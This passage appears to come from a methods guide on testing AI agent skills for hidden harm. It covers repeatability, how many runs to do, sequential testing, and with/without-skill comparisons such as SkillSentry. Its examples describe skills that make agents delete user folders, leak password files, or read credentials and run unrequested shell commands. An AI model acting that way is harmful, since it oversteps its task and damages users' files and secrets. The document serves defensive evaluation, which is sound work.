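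The benchmark gave all five runs the same verdict in 22 of the 43 tasks. That verdict was almost always "fail", so the study mainly shows that a weak agent fails in different ways. There was no task in which the agent passed all five runs and also changed the substance of an order. Both models were small and compressed to run on a single consumer GPU, and Bellibatlu and colleagues don't expect their rates to hold elsewhere.

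Their method is still useful for skills. Before the first run, the tester has to decide which differences count. A new timestamp in the invoice summary probably doesn't count, but a different destination for a file does.

The tester also has to choose a measure that doesn't depend on the number of runs. The share of tasks in which at least two runs differ can rise but not fall as the tester adds runs, so a figure from five runs isn't comparable with one from ten. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report the average share of pairs of runs that differ. For Llama, this average was 33% at a temperature of 0.05 and 78% at 0.7.

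### Making the model's output repeatable

Deterministic inference means that the same prompt and settings always produce the same output, whatever else the server is doing. In its Feynman test, Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by making the server add numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds with this change and 26 without it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, a program for running open models. Over 50 trials, the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs for a set of prompts, and the deterministic mode gave one.

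The slowdown from requiring deterministic output depends heavily on the server. In *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that needed deterministic output to ten ordinary ones cut a server's total throughput by 56%. In the CoRun study, Zhao, Yang and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% when the server always added numbers in a fixed order. Their own system pads each batch to the same size while the model writes, so the server can keep most of its faster methods. It handled 15% to 324% more work than the fixed-order approach. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more delay for a commercial system with fixed hardware and software. These studies used different models and workloads, so their figures can't be used to rank the methods. A tester with a few hundred runs can accept a slowdown that would be too great for a public service.

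Deterministic modes don't always produce identical token scores. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw scores bit by bit in the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another program for running open models. With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode matched in every comparison. With Gemma3-4B, all four deterministic set-ups produced mismatches, both when the batch changed and when the server reused stored work from an earlier request. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change the chosen token, so the text may vary less than the scores do.

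Results from Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Vosti works on one GPU at a time and is slower than the ordinary modes of the other two programs. Its guarantee holds only while the model, hardware and software stay the same.

All these methods require a tester to run the model on a server they control, so they don't help someone who tests a skill with Claude or GPT through the provider's service. OpenAI once offered a setting for the seed, the number from which the random draws start, but a user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* notes that OpenAI has marked it as deprecated and that it never guaranteed identical output.

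Where a fixed seed does work, it makes five runs "one draw repeated", as Bellibatlu and colleagues put it. If a tester runs the invoice skill 20 times with one seed and everything else held constant, there is a 5% chance that all 20 runs delete the folder and a 95% chance that none do. Either way, the tester learns no more than from a single run. A fixed seed makes a finding reproducible, but it shows only one of the paths that users will meet.

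With a self-hosted model, a tester can avoid the choice by giving every run its own seed and recording it. CoRun, for example, ties the random draws to each request, so a seeded run repeats even at ordinary temperatures. The runs then vary as they would for users, and the tester can repeat the one that deleted the folder, but only if the tools return the same responses.

### Recording and replaying

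To hold the tools constant, a tester can record each response from an outside service and return the same one in later runs. The model's choices can still vary. A recording only covers requests made in an earlier run, and runs tend to diverge early. When the agent makes a request that wasn't recorded, the replay tool has to fetch a live response, return an invented one or stop the run. If the run stops before it reaches the behaviour being tested, the result is unresolved.

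A test environment that returns made-up success messages may produce agent behaviour that users would never see. MedAgentBench returns a success message for any order in a readable format. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent one such order to the real record server at two addresses that the agents had used. The server accepted it at one address and returned an error at the other. An agent that received the error could have corrected itself.

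A tester can also replay the agent's actions without having the model choose them again. Azevedo and colleagues' ARIA records every tap and swipe and turns them into a script. The replay leaves out the three agents that chose and checked those actions, and uses only the one that judges the final screen. The tester can then check whether a new version of the car's software responds differently to the same input, using fewer model calls than a full run.

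For a skill, such a replay tests the scripts and the environment, but not the model's choices. If one run deleted the working folder, replaying its commands can confirm which files disappear. It can also show whether a corrected script handles the same arguments correctly. But if the skill's author rewrites the vague line about tidying up, the replay will still delete the folder, because no model reads the new line. The tester needs new runs to test the rewrite.

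Huo and colleagues find that current testing frameworks offer little support for controlling, replaying or even logging the random parts of a run.

### Restarting from a saved state

A third option is to save a run just before the decision being studied and continue from there many times. With the invoice skill, the tester could save the state once the summary exists and then let the model finish the task 100 times. Each continuation is much shorter than a full run, and the decision is still left to the model. The saved state has to include the conversation, the files and the running processes.

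The result is the chance of deletion from that saved state, which may differ from the chance per run. If the agent wrote many intermediate files in the saved run, it may be more likely than usual to delete files. Saving states from several independent runs reduces this problem. States chosen because they look risky will give too high a figure for ordinary use, but they are useful for finding out whether a behaviour is possible.

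Some providers limit where a restart can begin and what the tester can change. Anthropic's interface for Claude Fable 5.2 rejects requests that start the model's reply for it, so a tester can't resume in the middle of a message, as the Django example would require. In Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic ties the model's stored reasoning to everything before it, including the system prompt, the tool list and all earlier messages. A tester should be able to continue an unchanged conversation as often as needed. But editing the skill's text in a saved conversation may cause an error, so a comparison of two versions of a skill should start before the model has read either one.

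## How many times to run a test

A tester who can't make the agent repeat itself has to run the test more than once. How many runs this takes depends on how rare a behaviour the test has to catch. If a behaviour appears in one run with probability p, one run misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

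1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To plan a test, the tester sets this chance to a target such as 95% and solves for n. For 95%, n is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up, or roughly 3/p when p is small.

| Per-run probability (p) | Chance of a sighting in 5 runs | Chance in 20 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | over 99% | 5 |
| 0.3 | 83% | over 99% | 9 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 64% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 18% | 299 |

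In the invented invoice skill, behaviour A (deleting the working folder) has a probability p of 0.05 on each run. Five runs have only a 23% chance of showing it, so about three testers in four would see no deletion and pass the skill. Even with 59 runs, about one tester in 20 would see no deletion, so a batch of runs without one doesn't prove that p is zero.

The tester doesn't know p in advance, so they have to choose the smallest value worth catching, based on the harm and how often people will use the skill. If the firm files invoices 250 times a year, a deletion that happens in 1% of runs has a 92% chance of happening at least once in the first year. That risk may justify 299 test runs, though a misspelt heading at the same rate would not.

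Only runs that could have shown the behaviour count towards n. If crashes leave 12 usable runs out of 20, the chance of seeing a deletion falls from 64% to 46%.

### Runs that share a hidden condition

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Resetting the sandbox stops one run from affecting the next, but runs can still share something the tester hasn't noticed.

Behaviour B, the password leak, can happen only if the environment contains a password file. About 2% of ordinary environments do, and the leak happens in half of the runs in them. If a tester does 300 runs, each in a freshly chosen environment, the chance of seeing a leak is 95%. If the tester instead does 30 runs in each of ten environments, the chance falls to 18%, which is the chance that at least one of the ten contains a password file. With a decoy password file in the sandbox, p is 0.5 and five runs are enough.

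*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) states that when runs share a hidden condition, the chance that all of them succeed is at least as high as the formula for independent runs gives. By the same reasoning, the chance of at least one sighting is at most what the planning formula gives. The paper recommends comparing the observed results with the formula and looking for a shared cause if the gap is large. In the invoice test, leaks that all come from one or two environments would suggest a shared cause.

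### Can it ever happen, and does it always hold?

Agent benchmarks often use two measures with similar names. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a task with success rate r and independent attempts, pass@k is 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ, which is the planning formula again, and pass^k is rᵏ.

A skill tester can count any clear yes-or-no outcome as a "success". The tester counts each deletion as a success and uses pass@k to find out whether a deletion can ever happen. The tester counts each run without a deletion as a success and uses pass^k to find out whether the skill always avoids deleting the user's files. For behaviour A and five runs, pass@k is 23% and pass^k is 77%.

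Confusing pass@k with pass^k can make a skill look much better than it is. If a tester reports pass@5 for correctly filed invoices, a skill that fails four of its five runs gets full credit. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that program business software, reports pass^5 and leaves out pass@k because its intended users wouldn't keep retrying. Someone whose files a skill has deleted wouldn't keep retrying either.

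To estimate either measure, the tester does n runs of a task, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes, c. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs from n, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The formulas calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs from the n that contain at least one success, or only successes. Suppose 20 runs of the invoice skill include one deletion. A quarter of the possible groups of five include that run, so the estimated chance of at least one deletion in five runs is 25%, and the estimated chance of none is 75%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that both formulas require earlier attempts to leave nothing changed for later ones.

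Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. The error can be large when there are few runs. If an agent succeeds half the time, the true pass^5 is 3.1%, but the estimate from five runs averages 11%. They also warn that when all runs of a task succeed or all fail, the usual estimate of the standard error is zero, which makes a small test look perfectly precise.

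For a set of tasks, the tester should make a separate estimate for each task and then average the estimates, because success rates can vary widely between tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues report an average success rate of 34.4% for DeepSWE-preview. If the rate had been the same for every task, the model would have solved 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 0.5% every time. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time, because it nearly always solved some tasks and almost never solved others. The stronger model Devstral-2, in the simpler of the study's two host programs, solved 63.5% in one attempt, 76.2% at least once in five and 49.1% every time.

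Whether an agent "always" or "never" solves a task also depends on the number of runs. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), a study of web agents, the number of tasks classed as hard fell from 188 after one run to 158 after five, because later runs solved some of them. The number classed as easy fell from 38 to 14. Neither count had clearly levelled off by the fifth run.

### More tasks or more repeats

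A tester with a budget of 200 runs could do 20 tasks ten times each or 40 tasks five times each. Suppose the aim is to estimate how often the invoice skill files everything correctly, for invoices in general. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average success rate as:

Var = (t² + E[r(1 − r)] / N) / M

Here M is the number of tasks, N is the number of repeats of each, r is a task's success rate, and t² is the variance of r across tasks. E[r(1 − r)] is the average variance between runs of the same task. More repeats reduce only the term containing E[r(1 − r)], while more tasks also reduce the term containing t².

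If the average success rate is 0.5 and t² is 0.04, then E[r(1 − r)] is 0.21. Running 20 tasks ten times each gives a standard error (the square root of the variance) of 5.5 percentage points. Running 40 tasks five times each also takes 200 runs, but lowers the standard error to 4.5 points. Running 200 tasks once each lowers it to 3.5 points. With only 20 tasks, even unlimited repeats would leave a standard error of about 4.5 points.

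A common mistake is to treat all 200 runs as separate tasks, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points however the tester divides them between tasks and repeats. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, this mistake made the standard error 2.9 times too small.

If the tester cares only about the exact tasks in the test, differences between tasks don't add uncertainty. The standard error is then 3.2 points for either way of dividing the 200 runs. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports results for a small coding agent that ran each of 128 tasks eight times. The agent solved 83 tasks in no runs, 10 in every run and 35 in only some runs. For a total over 512 runs, the formula that treats every run as a separate task gives a standard error of 1.75 points, while counting only the variation within tasks gives 1.01.

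Even on a fixed set of tasks, comparing two agents can take many runs if their scores are close. From the typical variation in their data, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each agent needs nine runs of the whole 500-task benchmark to give an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. A 1-point difference takes 36 runs per agent, and a 5-point difference takes two.

More tasks also help a tester find rare harm. Spreading a fixed number of runs over more independently chosen tasks never lowers the chance of seeing the harm at least once, and for behaviour B it raised that chance from 18% to 95%. The tester still needs repeats to find out how often something happens in one particular situation. Once a leak has appeared, for example, the tester can repeat that task to see whether the leak happens half the time or every time.

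Tasks don't all need the same number of runs. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robot control by language models, kept all 42 of its tasks but ran the most uncertain ones on four layouts each. This took 111 runs and gave a steadier overall score than running every task three times, which took 126. But it first took eight rounds of testing to find the uncertain tasks, so the approach suits a test that will be reused many times.

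Adding tasks reduces only some kinds of uncertainty. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed 22 benchmarks to see how reliably they rank models, scoring reliability from 0 to 1. Where most of the uncertainty came from testing in too few host programs, even unlimited tasks would raise the score by at most 0.097. If people will use a skill in both Claude Code and Codex, some of the 200 runs should go to each.

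### How much repetition can gain

The best division of the budget depends on how much the tasks differ. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this as the share of all the variation that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = t² / (t² + E[r(1 − r)])

An ICC of 1 means each task gives the same result on every run, while an ICC of 0 means all tasks have the same success rate, so all the variation is between runs.

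Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the intraclass correlation (ICC) by running most models 64 times on each question. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, the ICC ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight models. These models are now old, but the ICC varied enough that a tester can't assume one value for all agents and tasks.

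An agent can have a higher ICC and still vary more between runs of the same question. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5's ICC was 0.629, about twice GPT-4o's, and Mustahsan and colleagues concluded from this that GPT-5 was more consistent. But their figures imply that GPT-5's variance between runs of the same question was also about twice as high, at 0.09 compared with 0.04. GPT-4o varied less because it nearly always failed, with an accuracy of 6.6%. Behaviour A would have an ICC of 0 because it is equally likely in every task, even though 95% of runs turn out the same way. A tester should therefore report the variance within tasks alongside the ICC, as Mustahsan and colleagues recommend.

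The ICC is more useful for deciding whether to repeat. Compared with one run per task, unlimited repeats can divide the variance of the average score by at most 1 + E[r(1 − r)]/t², which equals 1/ICC. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports this ceiling for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, based on five runs with each of two prompts, or 15,840 runs in all. The median ceiling was 1.34 and the highest was 1.71, so unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most.

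The gain was small because the models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so repeats had little variation to average out. Repeats can help more on other tests. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, an ICC of 0.304 means that repeats could narrow the interval by up to 45%. In the example with 20 invoice tasks, they could narrow it by up to 60%, because many of those tasks are moderately difficult.

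Zhou and colleagues had models write a program in one go, at a temperature of 0.3, and say that agents with tools need separate measurement. A skill tester should therefore use their method but not assume that the 14% figure applies to agents. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs per task to estimate the ceiling before deciding on more.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend far more runs for estimating the ICC, with 8 to 16 for most tasks and at least 32 for hard ones. Part of the disagreement comes from their formula, which uses the variance of the tasks' average scores to measure how much the tasks differ. With few runs, chance adds a lot to that variance, so the estimate starts too high and falls as runs are added. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions, it fell from 0.428 with two runs to 0.304 with 64. Zhou and colleagues subtract the variance due to chance, which avoids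 this bias.

The best number of repeats also depends on how much work a new task takes compared with another run. A new task may take more, because someone has to write the request, prepare the files, place the decoys and decide what counts as a finding. Zhou and colleagues give the best number as the square root of (E[r(1 − r)]/t²) × (work per task / work per run). If a new task takes as much work as ten runs, this gives about seven repeats for the invoice example but only one or two for their programming problems. Using somewhat more repeats than the best number makes little difference. In their data, five repeats gave an interval only 9% wider than the best number would have given, even if a task took a tenth of the work that would make five the best number.

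### Stopping early

A tester doesn't always have to finish the planned runs. If the question is whether the skill can delete the user's files, one deletion answers it. A tester who stops at the first deletion, or after 59 runs if there is none, would run the invoice skill 19 times on average.

A tester who stops at the first deletion can't use those runs to estimate how often deletions happen. Dividing one deletion by the number of runs gives 16% on average for a behaviour whose true rate is 5%, because a deletion that happens early by chance produces a high estimate. A tester who planned 59 runs for a 95% chance of catching the behaviour, but stops after 20 because nothing has happened, can claim only a 64% chance of having caught it.

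Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* that checking results partway through a test and acting on them invalidates ordinary significance tests and confidence intervals. When a tester compares two rates, each check is another chance for a random difference to seem real. If the tester checks five times at evenly spaced points and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the usual 5% level, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%.

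Sequential testing lets a tester check results before all the runs are finished by using a stricter significance threshold at each check. In Arviv and colleagues' version, the tester fixes the number of checks in advance and uses the same threshold for each, about 1.6% for five checks. The tester can also stop once the estimate is precise enough, a rate is clearly above or below a required level, or a useful difference has become unlikely. On a leaderboard of models that interpret images, stopping at a precision of ±2.5 points saved 80% of the cost. But Arviv and colleagues started with 600 examples and used an approximation for large samples, which is poorly suited to 20 runs in which a behaviour appears once.

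*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that stops testing an item or group of items once the estimate is precise enough. In nine settings, it would have cut 57% to 97% of 2,000 planned trials, and the average score changed by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reduction tended to be smallest for mid-range scores, where results vary most.

Such a rule can stop too early when an event is rare, because a long series of identical results looks precise. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, Pilditch's tool treats the uncertainty as five times as large, which delays stopping. The nine settings didn't test this safeguard because their lowest rate was about 5%, but Pilditch checked it separately. A tester who uses the tool to look for harm should count the harm as the "success", because the safeguard applies only near zero. If the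 tester counts clean runs instead, a skill that is clean 99.5% of the time gets no extra runs.

For a yes-or-no outcome, a tester can use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. The tester keeps a running tally of how much better one hypothesis fits the results than another. Suppose the firm would accept deletions in 1% of runs but not in 5%, and allows a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the skill and a 5% chance of wrongly accepting it. Each deletion adds ln(0.05/0.01), or 1.61, to the tally, and each clean run subtracts 0.041. The tester rejects the skill if the tally reaches 2.94 and accepts it if the tally falls to −2.94.

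The tester rejects the skill if it deletes files twice in the first eight runs or three times in the first 48. If there are no deletions, the tester accepts it after 72 runs. Each deletion means about 39 more clean runs before acceptance. A fixed-size test with the same error rates would need 181 runs. The saving is largest when the skill is much better than the acceptable rate or much worse than the unacceptable one. A skill that deletes files in 2% or 3% of runs can keep the tally between the two limits for many runs, so the tester should also set a maximum number of runs and decide beforehand what to report if the test reaches it.

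### AgentAssay's verdicts and its claimed saving

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) is a program that checks whether an agent has become worse after a change to its prompt, tools or model. It replaces the usual pass or fail with three verdicts. The tester sets a required pass rate, runs the agent several times and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the requirement, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

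In Bhardwaj's example, the requirement is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its runs. After 50 runs, the interval goes from 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive after 100 runs. After 200 runs, the lower end reaches 85.3%, so the verdict is a pass. By the same rule, 20 clean runs of the invoice skill would be inconclusive against a requirement of 95%, because the interval extends down to 84%.

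AgentAssay's "inconclusive" verdict is a sensible way to stop a short test from passing a skill by default. It means the test had too few runs, and more will usually settle it. More of the same runs won't help if a test is "unresolved", meaning that it never reached the behaviour. AgentAssay's basic check also covers only the agent's final output, so a tester would have to add a check of the files to notice a deletion. The tester would also have to remove any runs that never loaded the skill.

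Bhardwaj claims that AgentAssay cuts the cost of testing by a factor of 5 to 20 with the same statistical guarantees. He derives this range by multiplying five savings, such as stopping early, using a cheaper model for some runs and reusing old traces, but he assumes a "typical range" for each saving rather than measuring it. The products also don't match the claimed range, since the cautious values in his proof give a factor of about 8 and the middle values about 43.

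The main experiment used four models and three kinds of task. Sequential testing stopped after 22 runs, 78% fewer than the 100 in the fixed test. But every agent passed every run, so there was no drop in the pass rate to find, and both methods had a detection rate of zero. The sequential test always stopped at exactly 22 runs because its tally moves by the same amount after each pass. The experiment therefore shows how many runs sequential testing needs to approve an agent that never fails, but not whether it would detect a worse agent as often as the fixed test.

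Bhardwaj also reports an 86% detection rate for a method that summarises each trace in 14 numbers, such as its length and mix of tools, and compares the summaries. The paper doesn't describe any deliberate change to the agents for this method to find, so nobody can tell which detections were false alarms. Experiments with planted faults were still in preparation.

The paper's largest saving, 100%, comes from analysing stored traces without new runs. This can work for some checks, such as whether past runs broke a rule. It can't test a new version of an agent, because no traces of that version exist yet, as Bhardwaj acknowledges in the proof.

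The runs in the experiments were also short, averaging between 106 and 561 tokens depending on the model, whereas Ji and colleagues' skill detector used about 14,100 tokens per skill. An agent has more chances to vary in a longer run, so a method that works on these short runs may do worse when testing skills.

Sequential testing itself has much better support, since its error rates follow from Wald's mathematics. For detecting a drop from a required pass rate of 90% to 80%, Bhardwaj predicts an average of 52 runs if the agent still passes 90% of the time and 34 if it has dropped to 80%, compared with 109 for a test with a fixed number of runs. The paper's own formulas, with the same settings, give about 54 in both cases. A tester can therefore expect to save about half the runs when the agent's true pass rate is 90% or 80%. The saving is larger when the true rate is well above 90% or well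 below 80%, and smaller when it is between the two.

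## Comparing runs with and without the skill

Repeated runs show how often a behaviour appears, but not whether the skill causes it. The task may require the behaviour, or the host agent may do the same thing without the skill, as Pandey and colleagues found with shell use. The same doubt applies to good results. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that solves a task with a skill installed might have solved it without the skill.

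Paired conditions are runs that share a task and starting state and differ in one chosen respect, such as whether the skill is installed. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) gives the example of a skill that teaches agents to use hf, the new command from the AI company Hugging Face, instead of the older huggingface-cli. The agent reliably typed the old command without the skill and switched to the new one when the skill was installed. Since nothing else had changed, the skill explains the switch.

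### Which conditions to pair

Most testers will start by comparing a run with the skill on to a run with it off. Any other installed skills should stay in place in both runs, as Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*. If the run with the skill off has no skills at all, the comparison mixes the effect of this skill with the effect of having any skills to search through.

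Uninstalling a skill removes both its description and its instructions, and the description may affect a run even if the agent never opens the skill. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) examines 81 cases in which an agent answered a question about US Treasury documents correctly without a set of skills and wrongly with it. Tank and Nama attributed 14 of these to the descriptions, because the agent had not opened any skill. They ran each task only once per condition, so some of the 14 may be due to chance. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) notes that separating the two effects requires a third condition, in which the model sees only the description.

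A placebo can show whether the content of a skill matters or whether any extra text would have the same effect. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents an automatically generated account of how a program fails. One agent fixed an average of 198 out of 300 bugs with the right account, 118 with no account, and 119 with the account of a different bug from the same project. A skill tester could install an unrelated skill of similar length as the placebo.

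Other pairs have a skill installed in both conditions. Running a task with and without a decoy shows whether the decoy triggers the behaviour. Running an old and a new version of a skill shows what an edit changed. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) also compares different skills on the same task, which helps users choose between them.

### SkillSentry's four runs

SkillSentry, the tool Li and colleagues presented in August 2026, varies both the skill and the decoy. It first lists the permitted files, operations, destinations and output, limited to what the advertised task needs. It bases this list on the skill's description, the user's input and the rules of the environment where the skill will run. A skill can't expand the list by requesting more permissions. For the invented invoice skill, the list would allow the agent to read PDFs in the inbox, sort them and write a summary, but not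 to copy a password file.

SkillSentry then reads the whole package and turns each suspicion into a test plan. Each plan names a possible trigger, the expected action, why that action would exceed the task, and the evidence that would prove it happened. Every part must cite something in the package, and a language model drops any plan that the citations don't support. For behaviour B (the password leak), the plan would cite the line about "account records", name a password file as the trigger, and give the file's contents in the output as the evidence.

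Each plan needs two environments. One contains only what the task requires, and the other adds the smallest decoy that the plan calls for. In each environment, the agent does the task once with the skill and once without it. For behaviour B, the chance of a leak in each run would be:

| Environment | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| No password file | 0% | 0% |
| Fake password file | 0% | 50% |

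If a run shows that the suspected behaviour also depends on another condition, SkillSentry adds that condition to the next test, provided the package also supports it.

Next, within each environment, SkillSentry removes every completed effect that also occurred without the skill. It keeps effects that occurred only with the skill, or whose target, result or final state differed with the skill. It then compares the remaining effects in the two environments to check whether the decoy triggered any new ones.

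To confirm a finding, SkillSentry checks that the remaining effect completed and that the cited part of the package explains it. A further review checks whether the advertised task legitimately needs the effect, and can clear a finding but not create one. If any effect remains after these steps, the verdict is "unsafe". If every required test finished and no effect remains, the verdict is "no verified violation". Otherwise it is "unresolved".

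One of Li and colleagues' cases is EmotionWise, a skill whose only stated function is to send text to an online service that returns emotion scores. SkillSentry allowed that request, but during the same task the agent also read local files and credentials and completed two shell commands. The agent took none of these additional actions without the skill, so SkillSentry classified the skill as malicious.

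The subtraction alone doesn't justify that verdict. An agent without the skill may never contact the service, so it wouldn't run the commands or read the access key that even a legitimate version of the skill might need. Li and colleagues don't say which credentials the agent read. The subtraction shows that the skill caused the extra actions, but whether they were wrong depends on the statement of what the task permits.

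A single set of four runs can also easily miss a behaviour. Behaviour B can appear in only one of the four runs, so one set misses it half the time. Behaviour A (deleting the working folder) can appear in both runs with the skill, but it occurs in only 5% of such runs, so one set misses it about 90% of the time and the skill may pass. SkillSentry can repeat the four runs with different random seeds, but Li and colleagues don't report how many seeds they used.

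### SkillSentry's results and cost

Li and colleagues compared SkillSentry with seven set-ups of three public scanners. On a benchmark that contains only harmful skills, SkillSentry caught 99.5% of them and the best scanner caught 89%. Two other benchmarks also contain clean skills, so they can be used to measure false alarms. The table includes the two strongest kinds of scanner, both of which use a language model to read the package.

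| Benchmark | Tool | Harmful skills caught | False alarms on clean skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillTrustBench | SkillSentry | 96.1% | 4.2% |
| SkillTrustBench | Cisco's scanner with a language model | 97.0% | 53.7% |
| SkillTrustBench | Skill Vetter in OpenClaw | 97.5% | 49.5% |
| MalSkillBench | SkillSentry | 94.7% | 2.3% |
| MalSkillBench | Cisco's scanner with a language model | 96.2% | 38.8% |
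| MalSkillBench | Skill Vetter in OpenClaw | 98.7% | 3.9% |

On SkillTrustBench, SkillSentry caught about as many harmful skills as the scanners but raised far fewer false alarms. On MalSkillBench, Skill Vetter caught more than SkillSentry and raised only slightly more false alarms, so the paired runs added little there. SkillSentry did better than the scanners on harmful skills disguised to avoid detection. When attackers had inserted harmful behaviour into clean skills, one scanner had an F1 score of 0.90 against SkillSentry's 0.86, but it raised false alarms on 29% of clean skills, compared with 4% for SkillSentry.

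Even SkillSentry's average false-alarm rate of 3.24% would leave testers with many false alarms to check in a real marketplace. If one skill in 300 is malicious, as in ESET's survey, they can expect about ten false alarms for every malicious skill they catch.

On a sample of 200 skills from SkillTrustBench, SkillSentry took 119 seconds and used about 195,000 tokens per skill, while Skill Vetter took 22 seconds and used about 4,000 tokens. SkillDetonate, which runs each skill once, used about 14,100 tokens. If SkillSentry does its four runs one after another, each lasts less than half a minute on average, which is too short for many real tasks.

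### Which parts of SkillSentry matter

Li and colleagues removed parts of SkillSentry one at a time to see what each contributes. Without the test plans drawn from the package, it found only 2% to 8% of harmful skills, depending on the benchmark, because ordinary tasks rarely met the conditions for harm. Reading the package alone, without running it, found 78% to 84%. Removing the runs without the skill raised the average false-alarm rate from 3.24% to 10%. Removing the check that an effect had completed raised it to 34%, because attempts then counted as violations.

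Li and colleagues don't state how many skills they used for these tests. Most of the percentages are multiples of 2 or 4, which would fit 50 skills from the all-harmful benchmark and 25 harmful and 25 clean skills from each of the other two. If so, the 2% to 8% results represent four of 100 harmful skills in total. This is so far below the full system's results that the difference is convincing even with a small sample. A tester who runs a skill on ordinary tasks without reading it first will probably miss most hidden harm.

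The evidence for the no-skill runs is weaker. On the same reading, 10% means five false alarms among 50 clean skills, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 22%. The true rate could therefore be close to the full system's 3.24%.

The 3.24% also seems to come from the complete benchmarks, not from the same 50 skills, and those 50 may have been harder. The review for legitimate uses can only clear skills, so removing it shouldn't make SkillSentry miss any harmful ones. Yet without this review, SkillSentry caught 76% of the harmful skills from SkillTrustBench, compared with 96% for the full system. Either the smaller sample was harder or the results vary a lot from run to run. The full system's results on that sample would help show which, but Li and colleagues don't report them.

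### How chance misleads a single pair

A single run without the skill is also an unreliable baseline. Suppose an agent opens files unrelated to its task in 10% of runs, whether or not the skill is installed. A tester who compares one run with the skill to one run without it will wrongly blame the skill if the agent opens such files only in the run with the skill. The chance of this is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. Over 50 such tests, the chance of making this mistake at least once is 1 − 0.91⁵⁰, or about 99%.

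Chance can also hide a real effect. If the agent happens to open the same files in the no-skill run, the subtraction removes them from the findings, even if the skill contains an instruction to open them.

Measured results also vary between runs. Smytzek and colleagues ran their coding agents repeatedly without changing anything. The number of bugs an agent fixed differed by at most seven between runs, but the outcome differed for 12 to 73 of the 300 bugs between any two runs. A tester who ran the agent once with a skill and once without it might attribute many of these differences to the skill.

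Repeating each condition can increase the chance of wrongly blaming the skill if the tester keeps the same rule. Suppose the tester does five runs with the skill and five without, and blames the skill if the agent opens unrelated files in at least one run with it but in none without it. That chance rises from 9% to 24%, because the agent has more opportunities to open the files while the skill is installed.

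Adding only no-skill runs does help. If the tester compares one run with the skill to 20 without it, the chance of wrongly blaming the skill falls to 0.1 × 0.9²⁰, or 1.2%. Over 50 tests, each with its own 20 no-skill runs, the chance of making this mistake at least once is still 46%, so the tester should repeat any test that links a problem to a skill before reporting it.

With several runs in each condition, the tester can compare how often the behaviour occurs. Assuming the skill makes no difference, Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one (the p-value). In 60 runs with the invoice skill, behaviour A appears three times on average. If the tester sees three deletions in those runs and none in 60 runs without the skill, p = 0.24, which is weak evidence. With none in 300 runs without the skill, p = 0.004. The tester can reuse those 300 runs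 for other skills or versions on the same tasks, as long as the model and the rest of the set-up stay the same.

### What replay can confirm

Li and colleagues also repeat suspicious operations. When SkillSentry repeated its test of the skill that deleted a folder despite a documented safeguard, it got the same result, which makes it less likely that the deletion was a one-off.

Replaying the recorded commands without the model can't show that the skill led the model to choose them. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) restarted coding runs from the middle by executing the recorded commands again in a fresh container, and 99.99% of the commands returned the same success or error code as before. But when the same model continued from that point at temperature 0, 50% to 96% of the continuations, depending on the set-up, took at least one action that differed from the original run.

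Gonuguntla studied what happens when another model takes over, using continuations by the same model as a control. A skill tester can add a similar control by comparing pairs of runs with identical setups. If two runs without the skill differ from each other as much as they differ from a run with it, the tester has no reason to attribute the difference to the skill.

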